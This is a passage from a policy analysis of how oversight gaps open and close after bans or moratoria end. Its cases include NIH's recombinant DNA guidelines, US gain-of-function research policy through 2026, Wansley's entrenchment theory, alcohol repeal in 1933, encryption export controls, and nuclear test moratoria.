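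NIH now wants to replace the Guidelines. The draft in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) would cover all biohazards, including unmodified pathogens, and reduce paperwork for low-risk work. It would apply to every project at an institution that receives any NIH funding. Compliance would still be a condition of award, and NIH asked the public how to encourage "voluntary compliance" at institutions it does not fund. The comment period closed on October 19, 2026, and the draft was still under consideration in late November.

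### Was it a success?

The favourable view of this approach rests on the good record of recombinant DNA research. Researchers stopped when colleagues asked them to, resumed within months under agreed precautions, and went on to produce new medicines. Nobody has documented an outbreak caused by a recombinant organism from a laboratory. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) treats consensus on norms as a recurring theme in the governance of genetic engineering and three other technologies. Molecular biologists had a strong consensus in 1975, which probably did more to secure compliance than the threat of losing a grant.

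Critics such as Susan Wright, a historian of science, and Sheldon Krimsky, who sat on the Cambridge board, object to what Asilomar left out. The organisers kept biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people off the agenda and concentrated on laboratory safety, which molecular biologists felt able to settle themselves. Once people saw the problem as containment, a technical committee at a funding agency seemed the natural place to deal with it. It was not an obvious place to discuss who should control the technology or whether some applications were desirable.

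Both views seem partly right. The Guidelines handled laboratory accidents well enough, at least among the people they covered. But their safety record is weaker evidence than it looks, because the hazards turned out to be smaller than the scientists had feared, and lax rules might have produced the same record. It is also little evidence of whether a company would comply voluntarily if the danger were real and ignoring it were very profitable. The critics have the stronger argument about industry, since the interagency committee had identified the omission in 1977 and Congress left it in place.

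### The gain-of-function pause

Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or stronger trait. Most of it is uncontroversial. The dispute is about the small part that could make a pathogen more likely to cause a pandemic.

In October 2014, after a series of safety lapses at federal laboratories, the US government paused new funding for research expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more transmissible or more harmful. It also asked researchers with existing grants or private money to stop voluntarily. According to press reports from 2017, the pause affected 21 projects at first, and NIH later made exceptions for ten. The pause was not a ban, since no law prohibited the work.

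The conditions for ending the pause were reasonably clear. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a federal advisory committee, would make recommendations, and the White House would then lead the writing of a policy to replace the pause (NSABB, 2016). NIH lifted the pause on December 19, 2017, after 38 months. On the same day, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes NIH, issued the replacement for federally funded research, a review framework called Potential Pandemic Pathogen Care and Oversight (P3CO).

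Under P3CO, an HHS agency considering a proposal had to refer it to the department if the research was "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen with pandemic potential. A panel then weighed the risks and benefits and advised the agency, which made the final decision. The Hill's *HHS policy for monitoring gain-of-function virus research unclear, GAO says* describes the advice as non-binding.

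The department had reviewed only three proposals by January 2023, all of them referred by NIH. The number may have been low because very few projects were dangerous enough to qualify, as supporters of the framework would expect, or because NIH read the test narrowly. Outsiders could not tell which, because they did not know what NIH had decided not to refer, and the department had much the same difficulty.

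### What GAO found

GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) traced the problem to the referral test. HHS had not defined "reasonably anticipated", so officials could interpret it subjectively and inconsistently. As a result, the department could not be sure it was reviewing all the research it should, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS oversight of pathogen research is lacking, report finds*. GAO recommended that HHS write a standard for the phrase and tell the public who sat on the review panel, what expertise they had and how they applied the criteria.

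GAO also repeated an older recommendation that one federal body assess the combined risks from all high-containment laboratories, including privately funded ones. HHS neither agreed nor disagreed with the recommendations on its review process. None of these had been carried out by December 2025, according to GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026). By contrast, federal departments had carried out 49 of the 58 recommendations GAO had made on pathogen research over the previous decade.

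Wolinetz (2024), who once ran NIH's science policy office, gave a Senate committee a more favourable assessment. She accepted that the American policies might be imperfect but thought they were arguably the most rigorous in the world, and pointed out that each had taken years of consultation. Her view is largely compatible with GAO's findings, because a country can have more elaborate rules than any other and still have an official apply an undefined test when deciding whether to refer a proposal.

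A dispute over EcoHealth Alliance, a research group in New York, shows how funding conditions work in practice. The group had an NIH grant for coronavirus research in Wuhan that required it to report certain results immediately. In 2021, NIH decided that EcoHealth had failed to do so, which the group disputed. In January 2025, after further findings about EcoHealth's oversight of the work, HHS barred it from federal funding for five years. Because the group relied largely on grants, this was nearly equivalent to shutting it down, but it came more than five years after the research.

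The other dispute, in 2022, concerned a coronavirus study at Boston University. NIH asked why the university had not consulted it beforehand. The university replied that it did not have to because it had paid for the experiments itself, although NIH grants had helped to develop some of the tools. Boston's public health commission had approved the work under the city's rules, so local law of the kind Cambridge introduced in 1977 covered a project whose federal status was in doubt.

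### A replacement for the replacement

In May 2024 the White House issued a broader policy to replace P3CO and an older set of rules on research that others could misuse. It was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. The day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which called for a new policy within 120 days and suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research at least until that policy was finished. GAO reports that NIH suspended the affected projects in June.

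The 120 days ran out on September 2, 2025. The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) is dated July 20, 2026, more than ten months late. The suspension continued throughout, so the delay held up researchers but left no gap in oversight of federally funded work. It may still have harmed the public. Infectious disease specialists quoted in Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) warn that restricting carefully regulated research could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks.

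The new policy sorts research by its likely results, such as making a biological agent more transmissible, and no longer relies mainly on a list of pathogens. It bars federal money for *dangerous* gain-of-function research, which covers projects that seek, achieve or have a substantial risk of producing such a result, where the consequences for society could be serious. A project that only has the potential to produce such a result cannot receive federal money until an independent federal review body advises that it is not in the prohibited category.

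Several provisions address weaknesses that GAO had found. Researchers must state in writing whether their proposals fall into either category, and the review body may audit up to a quarter of the negative answers each year. The policy also defines "potential" as a "non-trivial likelihood" in the judgement of relevant experts. That is better than no definition, but experts could easily disagree about what is trivial. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research* advises institutions to develop "defensible procedures" for telling a substantial risk from a mere possibility.

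The penalties are heavier too. An institution can lose its current funding and become ineligible for federal life-science funding for up to five years. Compliance also becomes a condition of payment under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times its losses from anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for federal money. Whistleblowers can bring these cases and keep a share of the proceeds.

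### What is in force in December 2026

The July policy has formally replaced P3CO and the 2024 policy, but much of what it requires was not yet in place when it was published. Agencies had 90 days, until October 18, to create the review body and 120 days, until November 17, to issue guidance. Institutions have until January 16, 2027, to set up their own review committees.

The 2025 suspension continues for projects that NIH has flagged as potentially dangerous. According to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the suspension will end once agencies have issued their guidance and the review body exists. Flagged projects can then go through review. In late November, after the deadline for guidance had passed, Harvard Medical School's list of regulatory changes for researchers, *Immediate*, still described NIH's requirements as pending and the projects as paused.

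This exit condition sensibly keeps the research suspended while there is no review body, much as mitochondrial donation stayed illegal while the HFEA's forms were unfinished. But it refers to "departments and agencies" in the plural, so a slow agency could arguably hold up projects at one that had finished. The policy also gives agencies 120 days for guidance in one place and 180 in another. A precise condition would let each agency resume funding when its own guidance and the shared review body were ready, and would set one deadline.

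### Publicly funded and private work

The NIH director's announcement of the policy (2026) called it the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research. That description is fair for federal funding, but the government concedes in a footnote to the policy that stopping all such research by American entities would need "additional statutory action".

The policy's reach depends on where the work happens. A federally funded university must screen all its life-science research, including projects paid for by companies or foundations, and report any dangerous or potentially dangerous projects to its main federal funder every year. For the privately funded projects, however, the government only "strongly" encourages plans to prevent and stop dangerous work. A company with no federal life-science funding does not have to screen or report under the policy. The government encourages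 it to adopt equivalent procedures and warns that failing to do so may affect its eligibility for federal money later, but this gives no incentive to a company that never intends to apply.

Private laboratories are still subject to some binding law. The Federal Select Agent Program, which HHS runs with the Department of Agriculture, regulates anyone who holds certain listed pathogens and toxins, whoever funds the work. It requires registration and security checks, and violations can lead to fines or prison. The list includes some potential pandemic pathogens, such as the original SARS virus. But it omits many others, and a list works poorly for pathogens that nobody has made yet, which is presumably part of why the new funding policy was based on results.

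The table lists the answers to the four questions for federally funded and private work in both cases. The private columns cover laboratories at companies that take no federal research money.

| Question | Recombinant DNA, NIH-funded (1976 on) | Recombinant DNA, private (1976 on) | Gain-of-function, federally funded (December 2026) | Gain-of-function, private (December 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
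| Who has authority? | NIH, through its grants | Some cities and states; later, product regulators | Funding agencies, through their awards | The Select Agent Program, for listed agents; some states |
| Whom do the duties cover? | Recipients, and soon their other recombinant DNA work | Everyone in places with a local law | Researchers and institutions that take federal life-science money | Everyone who holds a listed agent |
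| What is the penalty? | Loss of grants | Local fines or closure; otherwise nothing specific to the research | Loss of funding, ineligibility and False Claims Act liability | Fines or prison under select-agent law; otherwise little |
| Could the regulator act on the first day? | Largely, since the advisory committee already existed | Only where a local body existed | Not fully, but flagged projects stay suspended | Yes for listed agents; no reviewer exists for the rest |

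Florida is one of the states in the last column. In 2023 it prohibited research in the state that is likely to create an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen, whoever pays for it, and the state health department can go to court to stop a violation. A state law can fill a gap, as Cambridge's ordinance did, but a company can move its laboratory to another state, and a pandemic would cross state lines. The case for a national rule is much stronger for this research than it was for gummies or recombinant bacteria.

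It is not known how much privately funded research falls outside the funding conditions. Most research of this kind has probably depended on public money, so the conditions may cover nearly all of it for now. Recombinant DNA research also depended mostly on public money in 1974, but that changed within a few years. The new annual reports from universities should give officials some idea of the trend, but they will not cover companies that take no federal money, where data is most needed.

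Congress has not acted to close the gap either. The U.S. Senate's *Risky Research Review Act* would create an independent Life Sciences Research Security Board by statute, which would make it harder for a new president to replace than a White House policy. But the board would review only proposals for federal funding. The executive order had set a 180-day deadline, in early November 2025, for a strategy on research without federal money. A year later, Jones Day (2026) still described controls on privately funded work as something for an interagency working group to explore.

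## Why some gaps last for years and others close quickly

The gaps described so far range from about a week for Thai cannabis to almost eight years for intoxicating hemp in the United States. Thailand closed its gap faster because its health ministry had laws it could use at once. Differences in scientific knowledge don't explain it, since officials in Bangkok knew no more about THC than officials in Washington did.

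Wansley offers a fuller theory of why gaps last, which concerns politics as much as evidence. By contrast, when alcohol prohibition was repealed in 1933, most of the controls were ready within weeks.

### The industry grows while the agency waits

According to Wansley, a US agency must publish a proposal and answer every serious comment before it can issue a rule. Executive orders also require it to show that the benefits justify the costs, and a court can strike the rule down if the reasoning seems weak. Meeting these requirements takes evidence that may not exist yet for a new technology. Companies can add to the work by submitting large numbers of comments. An agency that expects to lose in court therefore tends to wait until it knows more.

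Meanwhile, an industry that may have started as a few start-ups with no lobbyists or trade association becomes richer and better organised, and it employs people who vote. Each company has a lot to lose from a strict rule, while the benefits are spread thinly across the public, so the companies fight harder. Wansley calls this interest group entrenchment. He also describes social norm entrenchment, in which people get used to a product and would resist restrictions even if nobody lobbied. He is uneasy about acting early to prevent that, since a majority that likes a product has a democratic claim to keep it. With either kind of entrenchment, the agency may be unable to get a strict rule adopted by the time it can justify one.

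His clearest example is fracking, which uses pressurised liquid to crack underground rock and release oil and gas. In 1998 a Texas producer, George Mitchell, worked out how to make it profitable in shale. Congress exempted most fracking from federal drinking-water permits in 2005. According to the activist group Common Cause, the oil and gas companies involved increased their annual lobbying spending from $29.1 million in 2001 to $110.2 million in 2010. The EPA did not publish a draft national assessment until 2015. It found some contaminated wells, no sign of widespread harm, and limited data. In September 2015 a Wyoming judge blocked the Interior Department's rule for fracking on federal land, stressing that nobody had shown "a single confirmed case" of the process contaminating groundwater.

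The sequence fits the theory, though the political opening may have been smaller than Wansley suggests. He places it around 1998, when only small independent producers were promoting the new method. But the wider oil and gas industry was already powerful and exempt from other environmental laws.

### A power to pause and experiment

Wansley would give agencies two new powers, one to organise experiments with a risky technology and one to stop its use everywhere else during the experiments. An agency could use them once it had shown that a serious risk was *plausible*, meaning consistent with existing science, even if no study had found harm. Fears about fluoride in drinking water would fail this test because the research contradicts them.

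He imagines a lottery for fracking sites in the early 2000s. Companies would have entered every site where they wanted to drill, and the EPA would have randomly assigned each site to one of three groups. Companies could have fracked freely in the first group, would have had to use a safety measure the EPA wanted to test in the second, and could not have fracked in the third. If groundwater then deteriorated much more often near the active sites, nobody could easily have blamed local geology or old wells.

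The moratorium would keep outside activity from spoiling the experiments' results and keep the industry from growing rich and organised before the results arrived. Courts could review when the moratorium started and ended and what it covered, but not the design of the experiments. The agency could keep the moratorium in place while it wrote a permanent rule, so the experiments could end without leaving a gap in oversight.

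A government considering lifting a ban already has most of the protection that Wansley wants Congress to create. The ban keeps the industry small, and officials can permit experiments as exceptions, as the FAA did with Boom Supersonic's test flights. If the government lifts the ban before learning anything, it gives up that protection.

Established companies might capture the agency and persuade it to impose a moratorium on their new competitors. Wansley answers that established companies also want bigger markets and can buy the newcomers. In 2012, for example, the tobacco company Lorillard bought the e-cigarette brand blu for $135 million. But he admits that nobody can know how tobacco companies would have behaved if the FDA had been able to impose a moratorium. His answer also depends on established companies being able to buy into the new market. If a new technology would make their factories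 worthless, they might well prefer the moratorium.

He concedes other limits. Researchers can't enrol children in a nicotine trial, although the effect on children may matter most, and some harms take decades to appear. For catastrophic risks, randomised experiments may be neither feasible nor ethical. The full version of his plan also needs Congress to pass a statute before the next industry arrives, and he thought Congress had a minimal chance of passing it. As a fallback, he suggests using tools agencies already have, such as interim rules that take effect before the public has commented.

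### How the theory has held up

By 2012, scholars were already arguing about the first step of the theory. Jason and Susan Yackee studied Interior Department rules and found little evidence that procedure was obstructing rulemaking, while Richard Pierce replied that their study was deficient. Wansley claims only that the hurdles are worst for new technologies, and takes no side on rulemaking in general. That distinction is reasonable, but it makes average rulemaking times weak evidence for or against his claim.

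Events since 2016 only partly fit the theory. The FDA's e-cigarette rule took effect months after his article came out, even though the big tobacco companies had already bought into the market. Congress voted in 2025 to ban most intoxicating hemp products, even though the industry was by then worth billions of dollars. Political openings can evidently return, but in both cases they returned late. This fits a weaker version of the theory, in which entrenchment makes rules slower and harder to pass but not impossible.

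Fracking went more as he expected. The Wyoming judge struck down the Interior Department's rule in 2016. An appeals court later set that ruling aside, but the Trump administration withdrew the rule in December 2017. However, the judge's main reason was that Congress had given the department no authority over fracking, and more evidence about groundwater would not have changed that.

Wansley feared that one bad crash would turn the public against self-driving cars, which might save many lives. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, and a robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors company, dragged and seriously injured another in San Francisco in 2023. Uber later sold its self-driving unit and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis, but their competitor Waymo kept expanding. The backlash seems to have hurt the companies involved much more than the technology.

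### Delays that lobbying doesn't explain

An agency may spend years finding out whether it has authority over a product. The FDA first tried to control e-cigarettes under the wrong statute, and some hemp vapes fell outside every category it regulated. Such delays can happen even if the science is clear and the industry is weak.

Public attention also tends to fade. It is often highest when the ban is repealed, and the legislators who campaigned for repeal then have what they wanted. The recombinant DNA bills of 1977 did not pass while people were still worried, and it didn't take a powerful industry to defeat them.

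Lack of money is a common reason that gaps last. Repealing a ban costs almost nothing, but a regulator has to pay for inspectors and laboratories every year. When the FDA began regulating e-cigarettes in 2016, it could not charge their makers the fees that cigarette companies pay towards its tobacco work. Without a budget, a regulator may have legal authority over a technology but no staff to exercise it.

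Supporters of the old ban can also delay the rules that replace it. If they help write licence conditions, they concede that the activity will continue, and they may make it respectable. Some civil-liberties groups in California had this worry about police facial recognition. Refusing to help can be rational for someone who hopes that problems during the gap will bring the ban back, and the return of the hemp ban suggests that this sometimes happens. But the products may be on sale for years first, and meanwhile the people most willing to work on the rules will be those who want them to be mild.

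### Alcohol in 1933

The United States avoided most of these delays when it repealed Prohibition. Congress proposed the Twenty-first Amendment on February 20, 1933, and Utah completed its ratification on December 5. Repeal came sooner than expected, while Congress was in recess, according to *Federal Alcohol Administration Act of 1935*, a short history from the Treasury bureau that now regulates alcohol. Still, the campaign had given states and private groups months to prepare. Congress had also legalised weak beer that April, so part of the trade was already running.

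Some of the planning came from people who had supported the ban. John D. Rockefeller Jr., a teetotaller who had backed Prohibition, paid for a study of what should replace it. *Toward Liquor Control*, by Raymond Fosdick and Albert Scott, came out that autumn and recommended state-run liquor shops, so that no private seller would profit from heavier drinking. Pennsylvania's governor, Gifford Pinchot, had also supported Prohibition. He called a special session of the legislature, which approved a state monopoly, and the board to run it was in place days before repeal. Some states took longer. Missouri, for example, did not pass its liquor control act until January 1934.

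The amendment also gave states clear authority over alcohol. Its second section forbids anyone to bring alcohol into a state in violation of that state's laws. A state could therefore open its own shops, license private ones or stay dry, as Mississippi did until 1966. The Farm Bill was much less explicit about states' power over hemp shops, and some states spent years in court defending their laws.

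President Roosevelt based the federal rules on a general emergency law, the National Industrial Recovery Act, which let him approve "codes of fair competition" for whole industries. O'Neill, who had dealt with liquor as a Treasury lawyer and official for more than twenty years, describes the system in *Federal Activity in Alcoholic Beverage Control* (1940). Roosevelt approved the distillers' code on November 26, 1933, and created the Federal Alcohol Control Administration on December 4 to enforce that code and five others. Repeal came the next day, and the agency promptly began issuing permits. The codes covered every branch of the trade except retailers, and they prohibited misleading labels, commercial bribery and shipments that broke state law. Anyone entering a covered branch other than brewing needed a permit, which the agency could revoke after a hearing. TTB calls the codes "voluntary",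 perhaps because the industry helped to draw them up, but that description is hard to reconcile with compulsory permits.

Some of these early controls worked badly. To prevent a rush of speculators, the agency gave distilling permits only to plants that already existed or were under construction, unless a hearing showed that the country needed more capacity. By September 1934 it had refused about 100 applications, and critics accused it of fostering a monopoly. The limit lasted until April 1935. The agency's attempt to ration imports also worked badly. It allowed about 12.8 million gallons for the first three months, and then more than 1,200 people applied to bring in another 50 million. It allowed some 700 of them a total of about 8 million gallons, then virtually abandoned the scheme in March 1934.

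The agency defended a pause on new distilleries as a way to prevent waste, but the pause protected companies that already had distilleries. This is the danger that the capture objection describes. The damage was limited because the agency could change its own codes, and it dropped the worst provisions in under a year and a half.

On May 27, 1935, the Supreme Court struck down the code system, including all six alcohol codes, in the *Schechter* case. Federal taxes and state licences remained, but the federal government could no longer stop convicted bootleggers from entering any part of the trade except distilling. Roosevelt signed the Federal Alcohol Administration Act on August 29, three months and two days later. By the strict count, the federal gap in permits and trade rules lasted at least that long, and longer if any of the new duties took effect after the signing. O'Neill says the old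 agency stopped functioning in May, while TTB says it lasted until August. Both may be right, because the agency probably had no codes to enforce that summer but still had to be formally abolished, which a section of the U.S. Code's *Federal Alcohol Administration Act* did.

The new law kept the permits and most of the trade rules but dropped the controls on prices, production and imports. It denied permits to anyone with a felony conviction in the previous five years or a federal liquor conviction in the previous three. The government could suspend a permit for a first violation and revoke it for later ones.

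Congress could move quickly because it was in session and had a working system to copy, and it also wanted the revenue. The stated purposes of U.S. Congress' *H. R. 8870* (1935), the bill that became the act, begin with "further protect the revenue" from alcohol. Federal taxes and duties on alcohol brought in about $636 million in 1939. A treasury that taxes every gallon has to know who is making it and where, so it has its own reason to pay for inspectors. Legal producers also gained from enforcement, since untaxed liquor undercut them. Illegal production continued, however, and officials were still destroying about 12,000 illegal stills a year in 1940.

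Several of Wansley's conditions were missing in this case, so it contradicts him less than it first appears to. Alcohol was familiar, and the procedural hurdles he blames hardly existed in 1933. Congress did not pass the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs most US rulemaking, until 1946, and the executive orders on costs and benefits date from the Reagan administration. The size of the industry is harder to reconcile with his theory. Distilleries that existed or were under construction at repeal could make more than 270 million gallons of spirits a year, about three times what Americans legally drank annually at the end of the decade, yet the industry did not prevent the 1935 act. Whether a large industry blocks regulation seems to depend partly on whether the rules benefit it, for example by protecting it from illegal competitors.

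### When a gap does little harm

Thierer (2022), in *Governing Emerging Technology in an Age of Policy Fragmentation and Disequilibrium*, gives reasons to doubt that the gap ought to be closed. A rule written too early may outlive its purpose. He cites a 2017 survey by the consultancy Deloitte, which found that 68 percent of US federal regulations had never been updated, though some may have needed no update. He would rely instead on soft law, which includes technical standards, industry codes, private certification and "sandboxes", in which companies try out products under supervision. People who are harmed can still sue, and agencies can still order recalls or pursue deceptive sellers.

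Thierer calls soft law a "second-best option" and accepts that it is less enforceable than ordinary law. He also says that formal rules, and perhaps even prohibition, may be justified for harms that are highly probable, immediate, irreversible or catastrophic.

Lawsuits are the weakest part of his case. As Wansley points out, a young company may be bankrupt before its victims can sue, and insurers avoid risks they can't estimate. Companies also hold much of the information about the harm their products do and have little reason to share it. These problems are mild when an established manufacturer sells something that injures people quickly and obviously, but serious when a start-up sells something that may cause disease in twenty years. An emerging technology is more likely to resemble the second case.

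A gap in oversight can also have benefits. While federal rules on fracking stayed light, natural gas grew from about 11 percent of US electricity generation in 1990 to 26 percent in 2014, partly by replacing coal. Gas emits roughly half as much carbon dioxide as coal for the same energy, although scientists dispute how much of this benefit leaking methane cancels out. A moratorium in the early 2000s would probably have slowed the growth of gas. Wansley himself accepts that the climate and economic benefits might outweigh the drawbacks, if companies can frack without creating other serious risks.

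Encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it, is a stronger case for relaxing controls. From the late 1970s the US government treated encryption products as munitions. A company could not sell a strong product abroad unless it gave officials a way to obtain the key. By the early 1990s, officials readily let companies export mass-market software only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many possibilities as a 40-bit one. In 1998 campaigners built a machine that found a 56-bit key in about 56 hours. At the same speed, it would have found a 40-bit key in about three seconds.

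Vermeer finds that export controls on encryption probably slowed the global spread of strong encryption but failed against the determined users who worried officials most. American software companies lost sales to foreign competitors, and weak encryption also spread in the United States. Engineers had built "export-grade" options into technical standards, and these were still causing security flaws in 2015. In 2023, researchers linked the same practice to flaws in police and emergency radios.

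The government relaxed the controls in stages. In late 1996 it moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's ordinary export rules, and it allowed 56-bit exports by companies that promised to add a way to recover keys. It dropped that condition in 1998. From January 2000 companies could export retail products of any strength to most countries after a single technical review. They still had to report many sales and could not sell to embargoed countries such as Iran and North Korea. Military encryption stayed on the munitions list, and breaking these rules remained a crime.

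By the strict count, there was no gap in export control. The case is good evidence that a government can relax a harmful restriction without disaster, but weak evidence that it could have done so with no controls left in force. Inside the United States, nobody needed a licence to use encryption before or after 1996. That market supports Thierer, since banks and websites adopted strong encryption largely through voluntary technical standards. Encryption also hindered the police, and the FBI complained in 2014 that it was keeping the bureau from evidence. Nobody outside government can tell how many investigations failed as a result.

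### Evidence that a gap was harmless

A lack of complaints proves little, because during a gap often nobody has the job of recording harm. The best evidence would start with measurements taken before the ban ended by someone other than the sellers. With fracking, for example, companies and residents argued about polluted wells partly because few people had tested the water before drilling began. Industry groups themselves have asked for such tests.

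Researchers need to compare those measurements with others, ideally from a similar place that had binding controls from the first day. If harm rose equally in both places, the gap probably wasn't the cause. If no such place exists, researchers can look at what happened when the controls arrived. If a licensing law was enforced but changed neither how sellers behaved nor how many people got hurt, its earlier absence probably did little harm.

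Claims that residual law protects people during a gap can be checked more directly. Someone defending the gap should be able to cite actual recalls and injured people who received compensation, and show that these covered a fair share of the injuries. For encryption, it helps to ask what the restriction still prevented just before it ended. If the people it targeted already had strong products, relaxing it can't have given them much.

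It also matters whether the government could still choose a strict rule when the gap ended. Even if nobody is injured during a gap, it might leave behind an industry that can defeat any future regulation. On Wansley's theory that would be a harm, but it would not show up in injury figures.

Detecting rare harms takes far more data than most gaps provide. If none of *n* users suffers a serious injury, the true injury rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95 percent confidence. With 10,000 users, that upper limit is 3 in 10,000, which would mean 3,000 injuries if ten million people later bought the product. By the same arithmetic, three years without a disaster after a ban ends are consistent, at that confidence level, with an average of one disaster a year.

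## Moratoria agreed between states

When a government lifts a domestic ban, its courts, police and general law remain. States that agree to a moratorium have no government above them, so no legislature can write replacement rules for all of them. If one state resumes the activity, the others usually lose their reason to hold back. A treaty can create duties that survive the moratorium, but only for the states that join it.

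The other states decide what penalty, if any, follows a breach. In 1961 the American strategist Fred Iklé argued that whether cheating is worthwhile depends on the political and military consequences of detection. DiNanno (2026) quoted him in *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation* when explaining why the US was content to let its last nuclear treaty with Russia expire.

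Most experience with moratoria between states involves nuclear technology. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on this experience for lessons about AI, though critics consider the two technologies too different for the comparison to be useful. Campaigners have also drafted treaties on AI.

### The test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

In the summer of 1958, experts from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva and agreed that supervising a ban on nuclear tests was technically possible. Eisenhower (1958) reported their conclusion in *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts* and offered the same day to suspend American tests for a year from the start of treaty negotiations, unless the Soviet Union resumed testing. Britain made a similar offer, and the talks opened on October 31.

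The three governments had no signed text, no inspectors and no agreed definition of a test. The Soviet Union carried out two more tests in the first days of November. Eisenhower complained about them in his *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1958) and said that the US was no longer bound by its offer, but he kept the suspension going. Scientists at Los Alamos later ran about 35 secret experiments with tiny nuclear yields, which the US government did not regard as weapons tests.

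Eisenhower had reasons beyond disarmament for considering a nuclear test moratorium. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), a documentary history from the National Security Archive, quotes him telling advisers in 1954 that accepting a moratorium could put the Russians "on the spot". A suspension improved the country's image, and he could end it without anyone's consent.

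In August 1959 the US and Britain extended their test suspensions to December 31. According to Time, the Soviet Union replied that it would not resume testing until another country did. On December 29, Eisenhower announced in *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* (1959) that the US considered itself "free to resume" but would give notice before any test. From January 1960, therefore, the pause in testing had no end date or exit condition and rested on separate statements that each government could withdraw.

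France had joined neither the talks nor the suspension. It exploded its first nuclear device in the Algerian Sahara on February 13, 1960, with a yield of about 70 kilotons, more than four times that of the Hiroshima bomb. It had tested three more by the end of April 1961. If Time described the Soviet promise correctly, the French tests had already freed the Soviet Union from it.

The Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing on September 1, 1961, more than 18 months after the first French test. In announcing the decision the day before, Moscow cited both international tension and the French tests. The French tests gave it an excuse, but the Berlin crisis fits the timing more closely, since East Germany began building the Wall on August 13. Andrei Sakharov, a leading Soviet weapons designer, later recalled that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had told scientists of the decision in July.

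| Year | Soviet tests | US tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 and 1960 | 0 | 0 |
| 1961 | 59, all from September on | 10, all from September on |
| 1962 | 79 | 96 |

The largest Soviet test, on October 30, 1961, yielded about 50 megatons, more than 3,000 times as much as the Hiroshima bomb. The tests of 1961 and 1962 probably account for more than half the explosive energy of all atmospheric testing.

The US resumed underground nuclear tests on September 15, 1961, but did not begin a large atmospheric series until late April 1962. The Soviet Union had planned its return to testing and the US had not, which gave the Soviets a lead of nearly eight months in atmospheric testing. Eisenhower had promised that weapons research would continue during the suspension, but atmospheric tests also needed ships, aircraft and instruments in the Pacific, which laboratory work could not replace.

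### Whether the collapse delayed a treaty

The US, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, also called the Limited Test Ban Treaty, on August 5, 1963. It forbids nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. A party must give three months' notice before leaving, whereas Moscow had given one day's notice before it resumed testing.

The collapse of the moratorium arguably delayed agreement on a test ban. It made American officials much more suspicious of Soviet promises, and President Kennedy said in March 1962 that the US would never again offer a moratorium without inspections. A ban on underground tests depended on inspections, because the seismic signal of a small explosion can resemble that of an earthquake. By early 1963 the US was asking for seven inspections a year and Khrushchev was offering two or three.

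The moratorium had held for nearly three years without producing a treaty. While it lasted, the Soviet Union got a halt to American testing without admitting any inspectors, so it had little reason to make concessions. After the moratorium collapsed, radioactive fallout alarmed the public, and both militaries completed many of the atmospheric tests they wanted. Burr and Montford think that pressure for testing on both sides ended the moratorium and shaped the treaty that followed. That pressure helps explain why the treaty still allowed underground testing.

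Neither account explains very well why a partial ban was agreed in 1963. Eisenhower had proposed a ban limited to the atmosphere in April 1959, and Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, proposed one again two days after the Soviet Union resumed testing. Khrushchev refused both times. He accepted in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments and his quarrel with China had worsened. The moratorium's collapse probably made a partial ban easier to reach and a complete one harder. The evidence for the second effect is stronger, since a complete ban is still not in force.

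The treaty greatly reduced fallout, but testing continued underground. About two-thirds of all American tests took place after 1963. France and China never joined, and France kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980.

### The American testing law of 1992

In 1992 Congress wrote the terms of a nuclear test moratorium into a statute. The Cold War had ended, and Russia and France had suspended their tests. The House passed a one-year moratorium. The White House's *Statement of Administration Policy* objected to it, partly because it would postpone safety improvements to nuclear weapons. According to the Congressional Record, Senator Bennett Johnston told the Senate that most of the stockpile lacked modern safety features, and he submitted a list of 32 accidents involving nuclear weapons.

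The result was the Hatfield-Exon-Mitchell amendment, which became section 507 of the U.S. Congress' *Public Law 102-377* (1992). It dealt separately with the pause, the limited resumption and the final halt.

| Period | What the statute allowed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| October 1992 to June 1993 | No underground tests | The US did not test |
| July 1993 to September 1996 | Up to 15 tests, under conditions | President Clinton extended the moratorium and used none of them |
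| From October 1996 | No underground tests "unless a foreign state conducts a nuclear test" | India tested on May 11, 1998 |

Before any test in the middle period, the president had to send Congress a report with a schedule of tests, a plan for making warheads safer and a plan for achieving a worldwide test ban by September 30, 1996. Congress then had 90 days, not counting longer recesses, to pass a joint resolution disapproving the report. Each report could cover at most five tests, all of devices with newly installed safety features, such as explosives that resist accidental detonation.

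The statute allowed two exceptions to the safety rule. In each reporting period, the president could order one test of another weapon's reliability if he certified that the test was vital to national security and Congress did not object within 60 days. He could also let Britain carry out one test in the US, which counted towards the American maximum.

This was an unusually careful way to relax a moratorium, since it specified the purpose and number of tests and kept Congress involved. Clinton chose not to use it, so nobody knows how well it would have worked. The conditions may have discouraged testing, but Clinton also wanted a worldwide treaty, and tests would have undermined his case for one.

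The final halt to US nuclear testing was much less carefully written. The version Senator Mark Hatfield introduced in August 1992 had no exceptions. The enacted version added that if a foreign state tests after September 30, 1996, "the prohibition on United States nuclear testing is lifted". The statutory ban therefore ended when India tested in May 1998, just over 19 months after it took effect, without a vote in Congress or a decision by the president. Pakistan tested later that month, and North Korea tested six times between 2006 and 2017.

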